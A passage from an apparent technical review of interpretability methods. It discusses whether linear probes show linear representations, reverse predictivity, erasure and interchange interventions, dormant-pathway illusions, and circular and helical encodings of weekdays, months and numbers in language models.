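Shuffled weights did not make XORs readable in LLaMA-2, but random weights can make properties readable if they vary smoothly with the input, such as the position of an object in a picture. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) uses a classic result about random networks to show that a wide enough one makes almost any such property linearly readable.

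The proof treats the neurons as a random sample, like the people interviewed in an opinion poll. Let *z* be the value of the property for a given input. Suppose each neuron that could be drawn has its own weight β, and the average of β times the neuron's output over all possible random draws equals *z*. Such weights exist for a wide class of smooth properties. If we draw *d* neurons at random and a probe gives each of them the weight β/*d*, the probe's output is the sample average, and its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*d*.

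The number of neurons needed depends on how large the weights have to be. Let *K* be the largest output that any neuron can have, and let *R* be the typical (root-mean-square) size of β, which is larger for more jagged properties. Then a layer with

*d* ≥ *K*²*R*² / (εδ)

neurons has a linear readout with a mean squared error of at most ε, except with probability δ. If *K* is 1 and *R* is 3, for instance, 1,800 neurons are enough to guarantee an error of at most 0.05 with 90% probability.

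This argument does not depend on training, which may help explain why Alain and Bengio's probes could identify digits in a network that still had random weights. For the same reason, a researcher who reports a successful probe should also report how well the same probe does on an untrained copy of the network.

### Predicting the activation from the property

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast two kinds of network in which a probe can succeed. In one, the property accounts for most of the variation in the activations. In the other, it is one faint direction among a great many unrelated ones, as it may be in a random network. They call the first kind a *linear world model* and define it by the equation

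activation = *Wz* + μ + ε

Here *z* is a list of properties, rescaled so that each has a variance of 1 and none is correlated with another. *W* contains a direction for each property, and μ is a constant. The remainder, ε, must be uncorrelated with *z* and have little variance compared with *Wz*. The definition concerns only how much of the variation in the activations is correlated with the chosen properties.

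To tell the two kinds apart, they run the prediction backwards. An ordinary probe predicts the property from the activation, and its *forward R²* is the share of the property's variance that it gets right. The *reverse R²* is the share of the activation's variance that a linear prediction from the property gets right. Muzellec and Kar proposed this measure, *reverse predictivity*, in 2025 for comparing artificial networks with brains. Since ε is uncorrelated with *z*, the best linear prediction of the activation is *Wz* + μ, and the error is ε. It follows that

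reverse *R*² = (variance of *Wz*) / (variance of *Wz* + variance of ε)

where each variance is a total over all the entries of the activation.

Suppose an activation has three entries, (*z*, 3*u*, 3*v*), where *z*, *u* and *v* are independent and each has a variance of 1. A probe with weights (1, 0, 0) recovers *z* perfectly, so the forward *R*² is 1. Tripling a quantity multiplies its variance by nine, so the entries have variances of 1, 9 and 9, which add up to 19. *z* predicts the first entry exactly but doesn't help predict the other two, so the reverse *R*² is 1/19, or about 5%. Adding more entries that are independent of *z* and have a variance of 9 would push the reverse *R*² towards zero, while the forward *R*² would stay at 1.

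A reverse *R*² can also be low because the activations vary along many directions. A single property can account for variation along only one direction, and in the example no direction has more than 9/19 of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore divide the reverse *R*² by the largest value that the same number of properties could reach. In the example, *z* reaches one-ninth of that maximum.

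Their second measure, *spectral concentration*, is how much of each leading principal component the properties predict, on average. These components are the directions along which the activations vary most, and the measure uses as many of them as there are properties. In the example, the leading component contains only *u* and *v*, so the score for *z* is zero. The third test is whether a probe still works when the setting changes.

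### Trained and untrained networks

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried these measures in a simulation where they knew the answer. Each input encoded a random point in a square through 256 fixed random waves, and the properties were the point's two coordinates. A small network with random weights already had a forward *R*² near 1 at a width of about 100, but its reverse *R*² was only about 0.2.

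They then trained networks of the same design to report the coordinates. At a width of 1,024, the forward *R*² was 1.000 whether or not training penalised large weights, but the reverse *R*² was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.78 without it. Reading a property from a direction along which activations vary little takes large weights, so penalising large weights favours activations that vary more with the property. Two networks can therefore be equally easy to probe even though the property accounts for different shares of the variation in their activations.

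A test on a real model used 10,000 scenes, each with four people and two animals, in two styles, aquatic and Western. Linear probes were trained to predict the positions of all six figures from the activations of DINOv3 and, for comparison, from those of a copy with random weights.

| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward *R*² | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse *R*² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of the attainable reverse *R*² (aquatic style) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
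| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with true positions, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true positions, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The untrained copy's forward *R*² depends heavily on how the probe is fitted. The copy's activations vary much less than the trained model's, so a fixed penalty on large weights restricts its probe more. When Kutluozen and colleagues tuned the penalty, the untrained forward *R*² doubled to 0.66, while the trained one rose only to 0.91. Most of what looks like a learned representation of position can therefore be present in an untrained network. Training mattered most for the animals, which are small and which the untrained copy located poorly.

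The gap is wider in the reverse direction. The positions account for about ten times as much of the variance in the trained model as in the untrained one, but still less than a fifth of the trained model's variance. DINOv3 is clearly more than a random network, but it is far from a linear world model of these positions.

To test transfer, Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on one style and used them on the other. They regard the result as the strongest sign of learned structure, because the gap between the trained and untrained networks was as large across styles as within one. But the gap stayed as large partly because the correlations for both networks fell by similar amounts. Probes on the model's summary vector, rescaled to suit the new style, explained only 16% of the variance in positions when transferred one way and 31% the other way. For the untrained network, the figures were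 1% and 2%, so training produced some directions that carry over between styles. The result was less clear for CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, whose average correlation across styles was 0.34, against 0.31 for an untrained copy.

The broader pattern held for photographs. When the properties were 40 attributes of celebrities' faces, DINOv3 and CLIP reached 0.28 to 0.36 of the attainable reverse *R*², compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for untrained copies.

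### What a low or high reverse *R*² means

Some simpler images gave the opposite result. On dSprites, a set of images of single shapes on a plain background, the reverse *R*² was 0.09 for trained DINOv3 and 0.61 for the untrained copy. On 3D Shapes, a similar set with coloured objects, the values were 0.11 and 0.67. In such images, a few properties like position, size and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels. The raw pixels of 3D Shapes have a reverse *R*² of 0.84. A network that stays close to its input can therefore score highly without having learned anything.

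The comparison between trained and untrained models can also depend on how the researcher codes the properties. For DINOv3 on 3D Shapes, the trained model had a lower reverse *R*² than the untrained copy when angles and hues were coded as points on a circle, but a higher one when they were coded as plain numbers. The coding changed which copy scored higher in two of the six combinations of model and picture set.

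Kutluozen and colleagues say that low scores rule out a linear world model of the chosen properties but not other encodings. Their variance measures give little weight to features that are rarely active, have faint directions or share directions in superposition. They also penalise curved encodings. In the example of (*z*, 3*u*, 3*v*), suppose *z* follows a bell curve and *u* is (*z*² − 1)/√2. This *u* also has a variance of 1 and no linear correlation with *z*, so the reverse *R*² is still 1/19, even though *z* now determines two of the three entries.

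A general-purpose network probably should not be a linear world model of any short list of properties, since it has many other things to represent. Within the DINOv3 family, the forward *R*² rose from 0.86 in the smallest model tested to 0.91 in the largest, while the reverse *R*² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. A linear probe could read the positions more accurately from the largest model's activations, even though the positions explained a smaller share of the variance in those activations.

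A more basic problem with using reverse *R*² to test whether a feature exists is that rescaling can change it without changing the network's behaviour. Suppose we multiply the first entry of the example by ten, giving (10*z*, 3*u*, 3*v*), and divide the next layer's weights for that entry by ten. The next layer receives the same weighted sums as before, but reverse *R*² rises from 1/19 (5%) to 100/118 (85%). Reverse *R*² measures how prominent a property is at a layer, and a network can compute just as well with a property that is not prominent. The transfer test is less affected by rescaling because a probe can undo it with its own weights, so transfer is the more useful of these tests for deciding whether a network has a feature, as opposed to how prominent the feature is.

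### Separating correlated properties

Reverse predictivity also does not show which of several correlated properties is responsible. Words and grammatical categories are closely linked, for example, so a probe for nouns may only be detecting particular words, which was Hewitt and Liang's original worry. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an *encoding probe*, which, like reverse predictivity, predicts activations from properties, but uses several sets of properties together. Shen and colleagues remove one set at a time, refit the probe and measure how much the unexplained variance increases. The increase is what that set contributes beyond all the others.

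They applied this to BERT, an early transformer trained on text, and to wav2vec2, a speech model. In both, removing grammatical properties made the prediction worse even when the probe still had information about the words. The activations therefore contain some grammatical information that word identity doesn't account for, though words contributed more than grammar did.

Speaker identity in the speech model wav2vec2 was the clearest case of a property that a linear probe can decode but that accounts for almost none of the activations. An ordinary linear probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. In the encoding probe, however, speech sounds contributed more to the activations than speaker identity did.

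Shen and colleagues also studied a version of wav2vec2 fine-tuned to recognise speakers. In its top layers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds better than chance. But removing speech sounds from the encoding probe's inputs barely changed how much variance it explained, while removing speaker identity left nearly all the variance unexplained. In a version fine-tuned to transcribe speech, the roles were reversed, and speaker identity could be decoded but contributed very little.

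The contributions depend on which properties the researcher includes. If two sets carry the same information, the remaining sets explain just as much after either one is removed, so both can seem unimportant even when together they explain a great deal. Shen and colleagues therefore also removed sets in pairs. They warn that a larger or more detailed set can appear to contribute more, and that their linear method can miss nonlinear relationships and measures only association. Finding out whether a network uses a property requires an intervention.

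## Does the network have to use a feature for it to count?

A probe can read a property that the network's output does not depend on. Suppose an activation has two entries, *z* and *u*, and the rest of the network computes its output from *u* alone. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads *z* perfectly, yet changing *z* never changes the output. Reverse predictivity would not reveal that *z* is unused, since *z* could vary far more than *u*. An *intervention*, which means changing an activation during a run and recording the effect on the output, would reveal it. A feature has *causal use* if interventions show that the output depends on it.

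### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists had this dispute first. They train linear classifiers on brain scans to identify what a person is looking at, and often conclude that the scanned area represents whatever the classifier can distinguish. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, named this inference the *decoder's dictum* and argued that it is false.

The argument for the dictum is that later brain areas, like the next layer of a network, should be able to read whatever a linear classifier can.

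Ritchie and colleagues replied that a classifier will use any difference between two sets of patterns. In the primary visual cortex, cells that respond to edges at a particular angle sit in columns no more than about two millimetres across. A scanner usually averages over cubes more than two millimetres wide, which should blur the columns together, yet classifiers can still decode the angle. They may be picking up uneven sampling of the columns, a bias in how the area maps the visual field, or responses to the border of the image. Similarly, one study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but 65% from an area specialised for motion, even though far more of the cells there respond to its direction.

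Failure to decode a feature doesn't show that the feature is absent, either. In part of the macaque brain, recordings from single neurons show that the cells strongly encode the identity of faces, but a classifier could not decode identity from scans of the same region.

Many of these examples depend on the coarseness of brain scans, whereas researchers who study artificial networks can record every value exactly. The general point still applies to artificial networks, because a classifier is trained to separate the labels, not to do so in the way the system does. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simple simulation in which a decoder based on the decimal features of numbers succeeded even though the simulated code was binary.

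Ritchie and colleagues wanted neuroscientists to connect decoding to behaviour. In two studies they describe, people categorised an object faster when the brain activity pattern it evoked lay further from the classifier's boundary. Researchers who study artificial networks can test more directly whether the network uses a feature, by changing the activation and rerunning the rest of the network.

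### Three conditions for representing something

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed tests of this kind for language models. On Harding's account, a layer's activations represent a property, relative to some task, if they meet three conditions:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform the task.
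- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for a particular input.

A successful probe establishes the first condition. To test the second, a researcher weakens the information about the property, leaves everything else alone and checks whether the model does worse at the task. But nobody knows how the later layers decode the property. Harding's solution is to train many probes of kinds that those layers could plausibly implement, and to require that the intervention make all of them less certain.

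An intervention that erases one property should not change the predictions of probes for other properties. In the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", for example, a model should prefer "waves" to "wave". An intervention meant to erase whether the nouns are singular or plural might also scramble what the activation encodes about the sentence's structure. The model would then lose its preference for "waves", and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had been using number.

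The third condition is meant to explain errors. Suppose a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects the model encoded "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the encoding to noun should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

Other philosophers dispute parts of this scheme. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) keeps the use condition but treats the misrepresentation condition as redundant for beliefs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops the misrepresentation condition, and it objects to defining representation relative to a task because an explanation that covers only one task is less general.

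### Erasing what a probe found

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by erasing a property. They first trained a linear probe and removed its direction *w* from every activation *h*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

Because *w* · *h*′ is zero for every input, that probe can no longer tell inputs apart. Another probe might still find the property along a different direction, so they trained a new one, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe was more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. (A probe for a property with many labels has one direction per label.) Then they passed the altered activations to the model's word-prediction step and counted how many words it still predicted correctly.

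They applied this to the 768-entry activations that BERT uses to predict words. BERT's accuracy was 94% before any erasure. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Commonest label (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
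| Word class, 45 types | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Word class, 12 types | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Erasing the 12 word classes lowered BERT's score by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by about 4, which is good evidence that BERT uses word class. The probe could also read phrase boundaries easily, but erasing them did not lower the score. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy barely correlated with the drop in score after erasure, though six is a small number for such a comparison.

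Elazar and colleagues also concluded that grammatical relations matter, but their evidence for this is weaker. Erasing them removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions did almost as much damage.

In this experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict. Elazar and colleagues repeated it with the word hidden, which is closer to how BERT was trained and lowered its accuracy to about 57%. Erasing information about where phrases end then lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. So BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries when it predicts a hidden word, even though it does not need them to repeat a word it is given. This supports Harding's view that whether a network uses a feature depends on the task. With the word hidden, erasing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by exactly as much as removing random directions.

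A null result could also mean that later steps use a nonlinear encoding of the property, since this method erases only what linear probes can find. Or the model may have finished using the property at an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suspected for phrase boundaries.

### Adding a direction or swapping part of an activation

Erasure tests whether the output needs a property. Steering tests whether adding a direction *v* is enough to change the output:

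*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the steering. If *v* is the direction *w* of a linear probe, adding (*t* − *r*)/‖*w*‖² times *w* changes the probe's reading from *r* to any chosen value *t*. When the output changes as expected, later layers evidently respond to the direction. But the network might never make such a change by itself, so successful steering is weaker evidence about how it normally works.

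An *interchange intervention* avoids some of this artificiality by taking the new value from a real run. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the activation from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. This is the main test in *causal abstraction*, a framework that Geiger and colleagues developed to check whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm.

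Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher proposes that it first computes *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. The researcher runs it on this input again, but replaces the part of the activation that supposedly holds *a* + *b* with the same part from a run on (7, 5, 4). If the proposal is right, that part now holds 12, and the network should output 12 + 3 = 15. If the part really holds *b* + *c*, the output should be 1 + 9 = 10. The researcher repeats this for many pairs of inputs and reports how often the output matches what the proposed algorithm would give.

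This test is stricter than steering because the output has to take a particular value, often one that neither original run produced. However, the score is informative only if researchers limit how they search for the part that holds *a* + *b*, because an unrestricted search can make almost any algorithm fit. The simplest version of the test swaps the whole activation between two inputs that differ in only one property. Harding points out that such pairs are hard to find outside simple settings, and that the researcher has to assume the second run encoded the property correctly, which may be what the test is supposed to establish.

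### A truth probe and the features behind it

In 2026, several teams compared whether a feature can be read from a network with whether the network uses it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe direction that separates true from false statements in a version of Gemma 2. They told the model to answer incorrectly when asked whether statements, such as claims about cities, were true. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to split the model's activations into parts. The team ranked these features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how much a small change in its strength would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False".

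The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%.

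Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18% of the answers, more than removing the 16 shared features did. This result does not support the title's suggestion that the probe had found something the model doesn't use. It would be a mistake to explain the probe by the features most aligned with it, because a feature's contribution to the probe's reading is its alignment multiplied by its strength. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 5 contributes 1.5. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features chosen by their contribution, 17.6% of the answers changed.

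### Vectors that steer a model towards an answer it does not show

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the opposite mismatch. It covers 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving a word's past tense, in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. For each task, Nadaf averaged a model's activations on prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average for prompts without them. Adding the resulting *function vector* to the activations for a prompt without examples often made the model perform the task.

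Nadaf then checked whether the correct answer was readable in runs without the vector, using the *logit lens*. This method applies the model's final step directly to an intermediate activation, skipping the layers in between, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Steering counted as successful if it produced the correct answer more than 10% of the time, and reading did if the answer was among the top ten tokens more than 10% of the time.

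| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

Only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model had a readable answer but failed steering, though Nadaf had expected many. In 10 others, steering worked but the logit lens could not read the answer. The most striking was capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1, where steering succeeded 88% of the time and the logit lens's accuracy never exceeded 5.6% at any layer. A small nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of these ten cases, but no readout Nadaf tried could find it in the other five.

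The function vector is itself a direction, so these results do not show that a model can use a feature without having a direction for it. The vector seems to work like an instruction ("name the capital") that later layers carry out. It worked best when Nadaf added it at an early layer, with more than twenty layers remaining. The readouts were used to look for the answer ("Paris") rather than the instruction, and Nadaf did not train a linear probe to detect which task the model was performing.

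The comparison also favours steering. Nadaf reported steering's best result over all layers and at least eight strengths, and usually accepted an answer anywhere in the first five generated tokens. With the logit lens, the answer had to appear in the prediction for the next token. The study still shows that researchers who monitor a model only for readable answers could miss an intervention that changes its behaviour.

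### Three grades of evidence in a robot model

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, proposed a graded scale. They studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction, and defined three grades for a property:

- **Weak decodability:** a linear probe predicts the property on new examples of the kind it was trained on.
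- **Strong decodability:** the same probe still gives the right value, without retraining, when someone changes the inputs that determine the property.
- **Steerability:** moving the activation along the probe's direction makes the model act as if the property had really changed.

The property was task progress, measured as the share of time left before the robot finished. At the first layer tested, a probe predicted it almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.95). The researchers then changed the instruction from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" while the robot was still moving towards the pear. The probe's reading hardly changed, so progress was only weakly decodable with this probe.

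A second probe, at a later layer, did respond to the change, but Bhardwaj and colleagues had trained it on examples with changed instructions, which they labelled as showing no progress. It is therefore weaker evidence of strong decodability than their definition requires. Its *R*² on ordinary examples was also only 0.33.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested steering by shifting the first layer's activation so that the probe's estimate of progress rose by 0.2, or a fifth of the task. Probes at later layers registered no change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task. The researchers concluded that progress is not steerable. But they tried only one direction, one layer and one strength, as they acknowledge, and the direction came from the probe that did not take the instruction into account. The model might respond to a direction from a better probe.

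A feature can meet a higher one of the three grades without meeting those below it. Nadaf's function vectors changed a model's answers in cases where the readouts could not recover the answer at all. It is therefore more useful to treat the grades as separate tests and report each result.

### When interventions mislead

Interventions can also give wrong answers, and Harding describes two ways this can happen. Later layers may contain a back-up mechanism that repairs the damage, so that a feature the network normally uses appears unimportant. The intervention may also push the activation far from any value it normally takes, and the network may then behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the feature. Both problems get worse as more layers separate the intervention from the output, so Harding suggests checking the intervention's effect on each later layer in turn.

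Random controls help with the second problem, as in the experiments on BERT. Tiwari and colleagues also checked that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time and that removing the shared features reduced the length of the activation by only about 6% on average.

Makelov and colleagues raised a subtler objection in 2024, which is that an intervention can work through a *dormant pathway*, a part of the network that normally does nothing. A small example shows how. Suppose an activation has three entries:

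- *a* equals the input *x*, but later layers ignore it.
- *b* is always 0, though later layers would respond to it.
- *c* also equals *x*, and later layers use it.

Suppose the output is 2*b* + *c*, which always equals *x* because *b* is 0 and *c* equals *x*. A researcher believes that the network represents *x* along the direction (1, 1, 0). A probe with these weights is always right, because it computes *a* + *b*, which equals *x*. To test the direction by interchange, the researcher takes a run with *x* = 0, where the activation is (0, 0, 0), and replaces its reading along the direction with the reading from a run with *x* = 1. This adds (½, ½, 0), and the output becomes 2 × ½ + 0 = 1, as if *x* had been 1. Erasure seems to confirm the result, since removing the direction from (1, 0, 1) leaves (½, −½, 1) and the output falls from 1 to 0.

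The direction (1, 1, 0) passes all three tests, yet the network computes its output entirely from *c*. The interventions worked because they moved *b* away from 0, which never happens in a normal run. One safeguard is to check whether the altered values lie within their usual range. Another is to repeat the swap without the component that doesn't affect later layers. Here that leaves only *b*, which is 0 in both runs, so the swap no longer has an effect. Swapping *c* still changes the output from 0 to 1.

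Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that even sensible explanations can qualify as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. A direction that a network does use may include a component that later layers ignore, so the presence of such a component does not show that the direction is an illusion. This is a fair point, but it does not show that the network uses (1, 1, 0), which loses its effect once the ignored component is removed. A researcher who claims causal use should therefore show that the effect remains after ignored components are removed, especially if they searched through many directions for one that changes the output.

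### Whether an unused property is a feature

One answer is that a readable property counts as a feature whether or not the network uses it. Some philosophers hold that to represent something is to carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that on this view, probes are directly relevant to whether a model represents the world. Lee and colleagues also use "feature" broadly, to mean anything researchers try to measure in a model's activations or change by intervening on them.

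This usage suits people who want to monitor a model. Bhardwaj and colleagues used their progress probe to detect when a robot was in trouble by checking whether its predicted progress fell behind schedule. They tested the detector on camera faults such as blur and added noise. Given one disturbed run and one normal run, it gave the disturbed run the higher score 96% of the time, compared with 89% for the better of two detectors trained on other kinds of fault. The detector worked even though they had found no sign that the robot's actions depended on the progress direction.

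The other answer is that a feature must help explain what the network does. Harding takes this view of representation, as do Ritchie and colleagues. Without this requirement, the digits readable from a random network would count as features, and so would XORs that are by-products of other computations. A list of features would then describe what a probe can extract from a layer, and it could grow without explaining how the network produces its output.

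The second answer fits better when the aim is to explain a network, and it is usually what researchers mean when they say that a network "represents" something. But it is hard to show that a feature is unused, because a failed intervention covers only one task, one layer and one way of changing the activation. BERT's phrase boundaries, for example, went from useless to slightly useful when the task changed. When a probe succeeds and an intervention does nothing, it is safest to say that the property is readable at that layer and that nobody has yet found the network using it.

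## What kinds of encoding does a linear probe miss?

If a network encodes a property without using a single direction, a linear probe may fail to detect the property, or may detect it but give a misleading picture of how it is encoded.

### Seven days on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) shows that some language models place the days of the week in order around a circle. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. A linear probe that uses Monday's direction as its weights outputs 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and less than zero for the other four days. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates Monday from the rest, and six similar probes can do the same for the other days, but none of the seven probes shows that the days form a cycle.

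Probes trained on other labels would give a hint of the circle. A linear probe trained to predict the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, would explain only 66% of the variance, because Sunday lies next to Monday on the circle. A probe for "Saturday or Sunday" would work, but one for "Monday or Wednesday" would fail, because a straight line across the circle can only separate consecutive days from the rest. Two linear probes trained to predict the horizontal and vertical coordinates would recover the circle exactly, but a researcher would have to suspect a circle before choosing those labels.

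Engels and colleagues found the circle without choosing labels in advance. They took sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped similar learned directions, and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. The plots for GPT-2 showed weekdays in a circle for one group, months for another, and the years of the twentieth century for a third. Mistral also had circles for weekdays and months.

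Several simpler features can also combine into a two-dimensional one. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because, however the axes are rotated, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other. The three circles in GPT-2 ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups on a score based on this definition. Engels and colleagues found few other examples that they could interpret, and they did not know whether their method had missed some or whether such features are rare.

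They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They replaced the day's two circle coordinates in the activation with those of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the scores of the possible answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, so later layers can evidently take the day from the circle.

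Finding a circle of weekdays or months in a model doesn't show that the model calculates by moving around it. GPT-2 has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The features it uses for the addition repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal numbers, rather than every 12, as the months do.

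A circle can form even if the model has no use for its shape. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, traced the circle of months to a regularity in text: how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. The main components of a table of these co-occurrences are waves, and the slowest pair gives each month its coordinates on a circle. The circle survived when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to a hidden variable, such as the time of year, that also affects many other words. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to other symmetries and used it to explain why language models place stars and other celestial objects on a sphere.

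### Between Monday and Tuesday

Researchers call a curved shape like this a *manifold* when a feature's values lie along it. But a smooth curve through the points for the seven days of the week does not show that the points in between mean anything. Olah suggested in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be evidence for treating the days as one continuous feature instead of seven separate ones.

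Engels and colleagues found some evidence of this in Mistral, where "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found more evidence by intervening on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They fitted a curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved activations along it. The model's most probable answer passed through the days in order. When they moved activations in a straight line instead, probability jumped between non-adjacent days and sometimes went to unrelated words.

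Moving between days in a straight line works badly because the days lie on a circle. On a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart, so the midpoint of the line between them is only 0.22 from the centre, where no day has a strong reading. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem with a model's estimate of a bell curve. Moving the model's activation in a straight line shifted the centre of the predicted curve but also made the curve too wide, while following the bend in activation space kept the width about right.

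Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute that the weekday circle is continuous. They point out that Wurgaft and colleagues changed activations at layer 28, close to the output, where a gradual change in the activation passes almost directly into the answer. When Gupta and colleagues made the same kind of change at layer 2, the output changed in steps, barely moving near each day and shifting quickly between days. They also measured how strongly small changes at layer 2 affected layer 28. This sensitivity had seven low points, one at each day. Earlier work had found that activations from normal runs tend to lie where sensitivity is low.

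They then looked for anything in the gaps between days. Clock times moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day's activation halfway to its neighbour changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size along a direction outside the circle moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

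Prompts that were uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", did not produce activations in the gaps between days either. As the prompts became more evenly balanced, the activations stayed close to one day's direction and moved towards the centre. At an even split, they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the prompt was certain.

Activations from natural text at first seemed scattered across the plane. Gupta and colleagues took excerpts ending in a weekday and substituted the other six days in each. They found that the preceding text shifted the activations for all seven days together. When they subtracted this shared shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

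This is good evidence that weekdays are closer to seven separate features arranged in a ring than to one continuous quantity. The sensitivity measurements are the weakest part of the evidence, because scores for the weekday names account for much of the pattern. Weekdays are also unusually discrete, so the result may not hold for manifolds for colour or age.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a related encoding of whole numbers. They recorded GPT-J's activations for the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into repeating waves. Strong waves repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, the activations also varied along something close to a straight line. To combine the two patterns, Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the number *a* with nine quantities: *a*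 itself, and

cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair places the number on a circle, and the circles and the straight line together form what the paper calls a generalised helix. The numbers 17 and 27, for example, share the same point on the circles for 2, 5 and 10 but have different positions on the circle for 100 and along the line. A linear probe for the size of a number could read the line and miss all four circles, which hold the information about the last digit.

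To test the helix, they ran the model on an addition problem with one number changed. They then replaced the changed number's activation with the helix version of the original number and measured how much the score for the original answer rose.

| Replacement | Rise in the score of the original answer |
|---|---|
| Whole original activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
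| Leading principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in *a* | 3.09 |

The helix recovered most of the effect of the whole activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. The polynomial, a smooth curve with no repeating part, recovered much less than the helix, so a number line is not enough to explain how the model adds. The helix did worse than the leading principal components on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so the model probably also encodes numbers in other ways.

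Circles suit addition because adding two numbers means adding their angles. To add 38 and 25 on the circle with period 10, start with 38 at eight-tenths of a turn and 25 at five-tenths. The angles add up to 1.3 turns, which is three-tenths past a full turn, so the last digit is 3. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this step in GPT-J mainly to the MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18. The circles' periods match those that Feucht and colleagues later found when Llama added months.

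### Counting the characters in a line

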